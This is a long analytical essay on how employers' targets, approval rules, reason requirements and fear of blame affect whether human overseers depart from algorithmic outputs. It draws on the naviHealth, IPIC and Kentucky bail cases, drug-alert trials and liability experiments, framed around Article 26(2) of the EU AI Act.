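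A manager can turn an alert into an order even if no written rule requires staff to follow it. *AI enters the exam room*, an early 2026 feature in Scientific American, describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. When a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid and that it could get into her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

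The hospital declined to discuss the case but said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. Hart's account shows that this policy can mean little in the moment, because he had to disobey a colleague to act on his disagreement with the software. He was lucky that a doctor was close enough to hear them. Otherwise, he would have had to choose between openly defying his colleague and going ahead with a treatment he thought dangerous.

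Hospitals can also wear nurses down with required checks. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false alarms, yet policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Such a rule lets nurses reject an alert after seeing the patient, but it takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that decisions remain with the care teams and that it rigorously tests its systems.

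### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

Reporting on the American company naviHealth suggests that targets can restrict departures even more tightly than approval rules. Its owner, UnitedHealth, is a large provider of Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people. A naviHealth algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with six million patient records (ThinkAdvisor, *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials*, 2023). A European equivalent could well be high-risk, since Annex III covers systems used by or for public authorities to decide who is eligible for public services, including healthcare.

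Ross and Herman, two reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated the algorithm in 2023 and obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. An article archived by the AI Incident Database reports that case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that naviHealth had fired her both for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

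STAT's summary of its series, on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, describes an "overall" target, which suggests that naviHealth measured the 1% as an average over many patients. That would leave case managers some room to depart from the prediction for individual patients. If the 1% applied to each patient, they would have almost none. One patient in the series had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is about four hours.

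Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, or 2,000 days in total. If her target allows the total to exceed the predictions by 3%, she has 60 extra days, enough to give 12 patients five more days each. If it allows 1%, she has 20 extra days, enough for four patients. If a fifth patient is just as ill, she has to refuse him, miss the target, or send someone else home earlier than predicted. Any target of this kind indirectly limits departures from the predictions, and the limit stays the same however many patients the algorithm got wrong.

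The case managers did not have the last word on coverage, and the company's physician reviewers could have counteracted the pressure on them. But the Association of Health Care Journalists reports that these doctors deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time. Two days before the insurer denied coverage to the patient with the 16.6-day prediction, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure and asserted that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. He evidently considered the prediction relevant, though that doesn't prove it determined his view.

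UnitedHealth and naviHealth dispute this account. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company does not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that the predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The companies could be right about their formal rules even if STAT is right about the targets. A case manager who will lose her job if her patients' stays differ from the predictions by more than 1% is under strong pressure to follow them, even if no rule requires her to.

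If the reported facts are accurate, a target like this would be one of the clearest breaches of Article 26(2) under the limited substantive reading, because it leaves a case manager who correctly departs from a prediction worse off than one who follows a wrong prediction.

### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies intentionally used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that they discipline and dismiss staff who deviate from the predictions, even when a patient needs more care. The families took much of this from STAT, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm STAT's reporting.

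The judge dismissed several claims because federal law took precedence over the state laws behind them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families argue that an algorithm made them instead. The case therefore depends on whether people really made the decisions, much like the GDPR cases about token human involvement, though here the question arises from a promise to customers.

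In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued an *Order* (2026) on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The company had produced material on how it evaluated and paid some of its medical directors, but objected to producing more. The court ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records back to November 2017 for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this type of care, but not the disciplinary files of every naviHealth employee. The records should show whether the targets affected people's pay and jobs, and what changed when the company introduced nH Predict.

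The court did not rule on whether UnitedHealth had used the algorithm to decide claims, leaving that for later. It cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the families' account, but a rise in denials cannot show on its own that staff wanted to depart from the predictions and were afraid to.

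The case is moving slowly. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the families opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The case was still pending in late September, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and that Cigna faces one over a different system that its doctors allegedly used to deny about one claim a second.

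Potter also explains the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The families allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only around 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. The low appeal rate matters more for overseers. If so few patients appeal, a case manager who follows a wrong prediction will almost never hear about it, whereas her employer can calculate every month how far she has departed from the predictions. In the threshold model, following a wrong output therefore has little consequence for her.

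### The employer's right to give instructions

An overseer normally cannot resist these pressures by insisting on her right to decide, because she is an employee and has to follow instructions. In Germany, for example, section 106 of the Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*) lets an employer specify the content, place and time of work at its reasonable discretion. Its instructions may not contradict the employment contract, a collective agreement, an agreement with the works council (the employees' elected representatives) or a statute.

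Whether a manager can restrict the recruiter's right to reject rankings therefore depends largely on where the supermarket has written it down. If the right is in her contract or an agreement with the works council, a manager cannot remove it by instruction. If it appears only in an internal guideline, where a company would most naturally put it, the manager may be able to narrow it with a later instruction, perhaps just an email telling recruiters not to interview anyone ranked below 100 this month.

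The recruiter could argue that Article 26(2) is a statutory limit on what her employer may tell her to do, because EU regulations apply directly in Germany and an instruction that removes the authority the deployer must give her would defeat the provision. The supermarket would reply that Article 26(2) sets out deployers' duties rather than employment terms, and that Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own activities. A court could also take Article 26(2) into account when deciding whether the instruction was reasonable. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

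Meanwhile, the recruiter has to decide what to do about the email. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2017 that employees need not obey an unreasonable instruction, even before a court has declared it unreasonable. But if she refuses and the instruction turns out to be valid, she generally bears the consequences. These can include a formal warning and eventually dismissal, a risk few people would take for an applicant they have never met.

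The works council may offer more practical protection. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council needs the council's consent for general appraisal criteria, and the council also has a say over technology that monitors employees' performance. The council could therefore refuse to approve an appraisal form on which recruiters lose marks for departing from rankings. This helps only where a works council exists and notices the problem.

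Some instructions about hiring leave the recruiter's authority intact. If a manager says that a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, recruiters can apply that criterion whatever the tool's ranking. The email about rank 100 is different because it makes the tool's output the criterion. A manager who reads an applicant's CV and overrules the recruiter has overseen the output herself, so the supermarket should make sure that she has the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires. If she tells the recruiter to follow the tool without reading the CV, nobody has overseen the output.

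### Why an employer may want control

Employers have good reason not to leave every departure to one person, because an overseer can be confidently wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended rejections, a recruiter who misjudged 100 sound rejections raised the expected number of errors from 44 to 140. A competent colleague who read those 100 CVs before the recruiter invited anyone could have prevented many of the added errors.

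Departures can also make decisions depend on who handles the case. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, the county found that call screeners decided differently from one another. Staff sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. A family can fairly complain if the outcome depends on who answered the phone. It is unclear whether the tool and its defaults solved this problem. A Stanford University evaluation found no evidence that individual screeners became more consistent, but it covered only 11 of them and would probably have detected only a very large change.

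Managers also need to know when a process has broken down. In late 2017, Allegheny's call screeners were short-staffed and overwhelmed, and they began sorting reports into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the reports in the least serious pile turned out to have high scores. The frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to notice it. The county then provided extra support and began monitoring the flow of cases. An agency that ended its monitoring whenever someone complained about pressure would lose the ability to catch this kind of failure.

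In hospitals, the case for requiring approval depends on what the alert leads to. Sepsis can kill quickly and a blood test usually does little harm, so it is easy to defend a rule that nurses must ask a doctor before skipping the test, even though the rule sometimes leads to a pointless test like Beebe's. The same reasoning does not support making Hart give fluids to a patient with failing kidneys until someone senior lets him stop. The fluids could have caused serious harm, so a sensible rule would have paused the treatment while he found a doctor.

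Approval rules are also a poor remedy for staff who trust a system too much. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A hospital that checks only departures will not check the decisions in which those nurses follow the algorithm. Clinicians in the same article warned that penalising nurses for overriding AI will make them rely on it more.

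### When a second check removes authority

Requiring approval to depart from an AI output can give the case a real second look, or it can ensure that the output stands. Much depends on what happens while the overseer waits. If the supermarket sends rejection emails at midnight and the manager takes two days to answer a request, the applicant will receive her rejection before the approval arrives. The same delay would do little harm if the request put the rejection on hold.

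The approver also has to decide on the merits of the case. A manager exercises oversight by reading the CV and concluding that the applicant lacks a required qualification. Refusing a departure because the team has already departed from too many rankings that month is enforcing a quota, even if it is labelled differently on the form.

If a departure from an AI output needs approval, the approver must also be free to depart from it. In Allegheny, supervisors had the power to override high scores, but they felt watched by the analytics team. At naviHealth, the doctors reportedly deferred to the algorithm. Moving a decision up one level achieves little if the approver is under the same pressure as the overseer, and it can make things worse because the junior employee learns that asking is pointless. A deployer that requires approval should therefore look at the approver's targets as well as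 the overseer's.

Asking for approval also takes time. If a request takes ten minutes and the recruiter still has to get through 300 rankings that day, she has to make up the time herself for each departure. The supermarket can allow for that time when it sets her workload, or have the manager look up the necessary information instead of asking her to assemble a file. These changes cannot fix a target like naviHealth's, because the purpose of such a target is to keep results close to the outputs.

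A supermarket that is worried about bad hiring decisions has as much reason to check the rankings its recruiters accept as the ones they depart from. In the earlier example, a recruiter under pressure departed from 40 of the 1,000 outputs and followed the other 960. On average, two of her departures were wrong, and so were 54 of the outputs she followed. A manager who reviewed only the 40 departures would find two errors and miss 54. If the manager instead reviewed 40 randomly chosen files in which the recruiter had agreed with the tool, she would find slightly more than two errors on average, so reviewing departures is not a better use of her time. Reviewing only departures would also teach the recruiter that she can avoid scrutiny by agreeing.

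## Does having to give reasons for a departure discourage it?

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its enforcement staff should look at next and what they might do. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its October 2024 analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

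The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. This extra step narrows the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting. But none of this contradicts Privacy International's description, because officials can be free to reject recommendations, and even encouraged to, while the software prompts them to justify only rejections.

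The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in a dispute about which parts of the documents could stay secret, and did not decide whether officials review recommendations properly. Privacy International raised that question with the ICO in August 2025 in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which objects to "design nudges" towards acceptance and argues that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. The ICO does not appear to have published an outcome, and there is no public sign that the Home Office has changed the explanation rule. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as opaque in October.

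The AI Act does not apply to the Home Office's use of IPIC in Britain. IPIC might not count as AI under the Act, because the Home Office says the tool "is not trained" and works through business rules, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Still, a provider could easily put the same accept and reject buttons on a high-risk system. A bigger limitation is the lack of figures on how often officials reject recommendations and how often they should have. Without those figures, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether having to explain a rejection discourages officials from making one.

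### Kentucky's judges

A 2011 law in the US state of Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. If the tool rated a defendant as low or moderate risk, the default was release without money bail, and a judge who departed from it had to give reasons.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the assessments became mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

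The duty to give reasons therefore did not keep judges close to the default for long. Its initial effect is harder to determine, because the law introduced it together with the mandatory assessment and the default. Judges may also have paid more attention to the tool while the reform was new.

The reform had less effect on who was in jail than one might expect from the 13 points. Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial. *Roadblock to Reform*, which she wrote with the economist Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. It is also not clear that judges were wrong to drift back. In Stevenson's study, missed court dates and crimes before trial increased along with releases, so some judges who departed from the default may have had good grounds.

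The threshold formula suggests why having to give reasons was a weak deterrent in Kentucky. A judge who departs from a recommendation to release usually makes the safer choice for herself. People will notice if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but few will notice if she sets bail for someone harmless. Suppose following a wrong recommendation is four times as bad for her as departing from a correct one (F = 4 and D = 1). If she doesn't have to give reasons, she departs when she thinks the recommendation has more than a 1/5, or 20%, chance of being wrong. If giving reasons adds a fixed burden c of 0.5, the threshold rises to 1.5/5, or 30%. Once she has a stock phrase to reuse, c might fall to 0.1 and the threshold to 22%, close to the original 20%.

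For the recruiter, by contrast, departing is the riskier choice. In the earlier example, a burden of the same size also raised her threshold by ten points, from 80% to 90%, so she would depart only when nearly certain.

### A barrier that is almost absolute

A reason box is a small obstacle. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much larger one in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both have a higher risk of bleeding.

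The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals into two groups. In one group, clinicians who tried to prescribe the combination got an alert and could not continue without calling the pharmacy, according to the International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. For the other group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist call the clinician to express concern.

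The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group facing the barrier and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the other group. The barrier therefore cut the share of reordered prescriptions by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the barrier group had received one of the drugs late. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that none of them came to harm. Strom said that introducing the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. He may have been counting the delay itself as harm. Departing from the alert was right for these four patients, and the barrier slowed their doctors down.

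The trial's main measure could not have shown this, because it counted a doctor giving up on a prescription as a desired response whether the prescription was unnecessary or urgent. A supermarket would make the same mistake if it introduced a long rejection form and then treated the falling override rate as a success.

A doctor who calls the pharmacy also speaks to someone who knows about drugs and may change the doctor's mind, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the effort of calling. A form offers no advice, so it might deter people less, or deter them for worse reasons.

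*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar barrier at a Japanese university hospital. To override an alert about a seriously dangerous drug combination, a doctor had to get that day's password from a pharmacist and then choose a reason from an on-screen list. Over a year, doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%). The hospital's records showed no incidents from these combinations up to 28 months later. The study shows that people will go to some trouble to depart from an alert when they are confident and departing is an accepted part of their job, but it had no comparison group without passwords, so it does not show how many more alerts doctors would otherwise have overridden.

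The hospital made doctors choose a reason from a list for every override, but it learned almost nothing from their answers. Although the list included an emergency, a changed dose and a long enough interval between the two drugs, nearly every doctor chose "others", and Nasuhara and colleagues had to abandon their plan to analyse the reasons.

Making people pause can still improve decisions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and most of the alerts interrupted the clinician's work. The serious exceptions include the Philadelphia delays and a hospital that had more infections after heart surgery when it introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics.

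All of these alerts applied fixed medical rules, and most concerned well-understood dangers. A ranking of job applicants is much less reliable than a warning about warfarin, so there is less reason to make departing from it difficult. Few experiments seem to vary only the paperwork for overriding an AI recommendation, even in 2025 and 2026. The bonus experiment by Holstein and colleagues is similar, but it changed what people earned for working out their own answers, not how much effort overriding took.

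### What written reasons are good for

A recruiter who wants to override the AI's output and invite a friend can do so with one click if nobody asks why. If she has to give a written reason, she must either lie or admit that the applicant is a friend. An honest recruiter may also find, when she tries to explain a departure, that her only reason is a vague liking for the applicant's cover letter.

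Having to give reasons could prevent many errors if overseers are overconfident. If writing them made the overconfident recruiter in the earlier example see that her 100 extra doubts were baseless, the expected errors would fall from 140 to 44. Even if it only discouraged her from departing in doubtful cases, she would make far fewer errors. Requiring reasons only for departures can make sense for an employer whose staff override far too often, but it makes things worse if their judgement is already good.

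The provider can also use the reasons to find out what went wrong. The supermarket might find that recruiters have rejected 40 rankings in a month. The count alone would not show why, but if recruiters mentioned forklift licences in 30 of their explanations, the tool is probably misreading licences, and the provider can fix it.

The person affected by a decision may need reasons most. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly and adversely affect them. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in most Annex III categories, and the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant whom the tool ranked 190th and the recruiter then rejected could ask for an explanation. Under the rule that reportedly applies to IPIC, the file would contain no reasons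 for rejecting her, because the recruiter agreed with the tool. It would contain reasons for the applicants who got interviews despite a low ranking, but they are the least likely to complain.

In Kentucky, by contrast, a judge who departed from the default was imposing money bail on someone the tool had rated as fairly safe, so her reasons gave the defendant something to challenge. A duty to explain departures is easier to defend when the departure leaves the person worse off than following the output would. When the departure leaves the person better off, the duty mostly protects the tool's outputs from being overruled, or protects competing applicants who will never see the file.

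Requiring reasons also favours knowledge that is easy to put into words. An experienced nurse may recognise that a patient is deteriorating before she can explain how she knows, and a caseworker may notice that a parent's story sounds rehearsed. The overseer described by Sterz and colleagues lets outputs stand because she doubts she could explain an override well, but she may be right that an output is wrong. If overseers cannot write "something seems wrong, I want to look again" on the form, the requirement will prevent some good departures along with the careless ones.

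### Logs and justifications

The AI Act imposes no general duty on employers to collect reasons for every override, but it does require logging.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

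A log might show that recruiter 14 opened an application at 10:02, saw a ranking of 190 and chose "invite" at 10:09. The software records this without any effort from her. Article 12 does not specifically mention overrides, although it would be hard to monitor a ranking tool without recording them. For remote biometric identification, it requires the logs to identify the people who verified a result, but even then it does not require those people to write down why they confirmed a match.

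Other laws may require reasons. German administrative law, for example, generally requires authorities to give reasons for written decisions, and that duty applies whether or not the official agreed with the software. The provider's instructions for use may also include a reason field among the oversight measures, in which case Article 26(1) would require the deployer to use it. A supermarket should therefore check before buying a recruitment tool whether the software prompts recruiters for an explanation only when they disagree with it, because the supermarket may not be able to change that later.

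Logs without explanations are easy to misread. The system at the Japanese hospital recorded 1,449 alerts in a year, which Nasuhara and colleagues reduced to 170 by combining repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs. Some doctors had cancelled an order when the alert appeared, thought about it and then ordered the same drugs again, so a single considered departure looked in the raw log like an acceptance followed by an override.

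Automatic logging can also put pressure on the recruiter. It takes none of her time, but a manager can use the logs to count how often she departs from the AI's output, much as Allegheny County's analytics team did with its supervisors. The AI Act's logging rules do not require a deployer to use logs to rank its staff.

### Four ways of asking

A deployer can ask for no reasons, for reasons only when overseers depart, for reasons whatever they decide, or for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision. A small extension of the threshold formula shows how these designs differ. Let r be the burden of giving reasons for a departure, and a the burden of giving them for an agreement. If departing has no other fixed cost, the recruiter departs only if

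p > (D + r − a) / (F + D)

Having to give reasons affects the overseer's choice only through the difference between r and a. If explaining a departure is as burdensome as explaining agreement with the AI output, the two burdens cancel out, and her threshold for departing is the same as if she had to give no reasons.

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her (F = D = 1), and that writing a reason takes two minutes and bothers her half as much as a mistake would (0.5). She has good judgement and faces the same 1,000 recommended rejections as before. The figures are again invented.

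| Design | Threshold | Expected errors | Reasons written | Time spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.5 | 44 | 0 | none |
| Departures only | 0.75 | 56 | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Both choices | 0.5 | 44 | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Random 5% of both | 0.5 | 44 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

If the supermarket asks for no reasons, the recruiter is free to use her judgement, but the supermarket learns little about how she uses it. It cannot easily tell a recruiter who reads every CV from one who clicks at random. If a court asked for proof that her involvement was more than symbolic, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber, the supermarket would have only timestamps to show.

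Requiring reasons only for departures seems to add little work, partly because the requirement prevents some of the departures it was meant to document. In the earlier example, the overseer stops departing from the AI output in the 60 doubtful cases. The reasons on file then all concern clear cases, and nearly all the errors are in files with no reasons.

Requiring reasons for both choices removes the bias against departing but takes up most of a working week. A recruiter who has to write 1,000 reasons will soon paste "agree with assessment" into the box, much as the Japanese doctors chose "others". The bias may then return, because she can explain an agreement by copying the tool's own explanation but has to write a new one for a departure. If the burden of explaining an agreement falls to 0.1 while that of explaining a departure stays at 0.5, the threshold for departing rises to 0.7, and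 she follows the tool in the doubtful cases again. Asking the same question every time, such as which fact about the applicant mattered most, instead of why she disagreed, would help. Requiring reasons for both choices is still worth the time when there are few decisions and each has grave consequences, such as whether to take a child into care.

Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, rather than in all of them, still balances the effort of agreeing and departing and takes a small fraction of the work, but only if the supermarket runs the sampling carefully. The software should select cases after the recruiter has decided, so that she can't take care over those and rush the rest. It should request her reasons immediately, while she still remembers the CV, and it should select agreements and departures at the same rate, or close to it.

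If the supermarket asks for reasons at the same 5% rate for departures and agreements, it will hear about only five or so of the recruiter's 100 departures in 1,000 outputs, too few to reveal a fault with forklift licences. If it instead asks about half of all departures and 5% of agreements, the threshold in the model rises to just over 0.61, and she follows the tool in all 60 doubtful cases. If it asks about 20% of departures, the threshold is about 0.54, and she still departs in those cases. An optional comment field would avoid the problem, since a recruiter who has spotted a fault in the tool often wants to report it, and one who has nothing to add can leave the field blank.

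Under the limited version of the substantive reading, which allows for some effort, a deployer would probably not breach Article 26(2) just by asking overseers for two lines explaining each departure. A requirement closer to the Philadelphia barrier would need a much better justification, such as a very reliable output or a departure that could kill someone. A supermarket that wants recruiters to phone head office before interviewing an applicant ranked 190th has neither justification.

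## Does fear of blame push overseers to follow the system?

Even after an employer abolishes override forms and quotas, recruiters will follow rankings they doubt if a mistake counts against them more when they have overruled the tool. In the threshold model, D, the loss from a mistaken departure, is then larger than F, the loss from following a wrong output. The evidence for such a gap is fairly good for doctors who end up in court, indirect for judges, and mixed for ordinary employees.

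### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's 2011 bail law is a good test because judges already had access to an algorithm's risk rating before the state attached a recommendation to it. The tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again. A court officer phoned the judge and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, release without money bail was the default for everyone below 14 points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges had to give a reason for departing from this default, but it could be as short as "flight risk".

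A recommendation may protect a judge from blame as well as inform her. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say that she did what the state recommended. She would face less blame for the mistake, which should lead her to release more people. If a recommendation mattered only for the information in it, the law should have had no effect, since the ratings were already available.

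Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. Judges began releasing more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share released this way rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Some of that rise could have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point line. After the reform, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The difference was already 6.5 percentage points before the reform, which leaves 6.2 attributable to the recommendation. She estimates that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law required it, and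 correcting for the cases where they had not gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of 30–40%, because judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants just above the line.

She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet their rate of lenient bail rose about 15 points, from 66%.

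In the earlier Kentucky example, the judge's threshold for departing from a release recommendation was 20%. If the recommendation halves the judge's blame for a bad release, F falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%.

Albright observed judges' decisions, though, not their fear of blame, and she infers the milder consequences of a mistake from those decisions. The judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they felt they should respect the state legislature that issued it, a reason that would not apply to a supermarket's ranking software. Her data also end in 2013, so they cannot explain why more than half of the increase in releases had disappeared by 2016.

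The Kentucky evidence also shows only that a recommendation can make following it safer. Albright has mostly anecdotes on whether it makes departing more dangerous. In one, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail killed people. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides more systematic evidence from judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. Their ability to assess defendants presumably did not change, so exposure to criticism is the likely explanation. The number of defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little, so following the algorithm more often had no obvious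 benefit. But voters may punish any release that goes wrong, and a judge who fears that would detain more people even without an algorithm.

### When jurors judge a doctor

Experiments can hold the harm constant and change only whether the person followed the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analyzed the remaining 1,356.

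Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame. (The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

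| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

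In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, those who went against the AI were rated 1.22 points lower, whichever dose it was. Giving the unusual dose lowered the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Doctors were therefore blamed somewhat for giving an unusual dose, but more for disagreeing with the AI. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was even rated slightly lower than one who gave the unusual dose on its advice.

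Because malpractice law favours standard care, legal scholars had expected doctors to be afraid to follow an AI that recommended something else.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the penalty for disagreeing fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. The two teams recruited through different survey panels, so it is hard to tell whether attitudes have changed. German adults penalised disagreement by 0.30 points when the doctor gave the standard dose and by only 0.07 when he gave the unusual one, and the 0.07 could easily be chance. They also rated rejecting unusual advice slightly above accepting it, but this difference was again too small to mean much.

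The German physicians matter most for a European reader, because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides the case. These physicians were more lenient than laypeople overall. When the doctor gave the unusual dose, they rated him 0.76 points lower if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the gap was 0.24 points and not statistically significant. German experts might therefore forgive a doctor who follows standard practice against an AI's advice. But the physicians in the study worked at four university hospitals, and many may never have written an opinion for a court.

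In all four groups, the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice was rated worst. He had departed from both the advice and normal practice, so his low rating doesn't prove much about the effect of the advice. The evidence that AI advice itself shifts blame comes from comparing doctors who gave the same dose but received different advice, and the differences in their ratings are modest outside the 2020 sample.

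### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged

The effect looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that an AI had found it.

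In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist missed the bleed without using AI. That fell to half when the AI had missed it too, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist disagreed. Compared with having no AI, making the same mistake as the AI therefore protected the radiologist only a little, while wrongly rejecting its finding hurt him a lot. In Kentucky the recommendation seems to have lowered F, whereas here the AI mainly raised D.

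The figures give a rough idea of how strong the incentive is. Suppose a radiologist cares only about losing a lawsuit over a mistake, and that D is 75 and F is 50. Her threshold is 75/125, or 60%, instead of 50%. She would follow an output she thought was 55% likely to be wrong, but not one she thought was 80% likely to be wrong. The earlier invented examples, in which D was four times F, assumed much more fear.

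The jurors may have been rational, since a radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI flags it has arguably been more careless than one who had no warning. A colleague's warning might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. It also covered only missed illness. A radiologist who reports a bleed where the AI found none may attract less blame if the report proves to be a false alarm.

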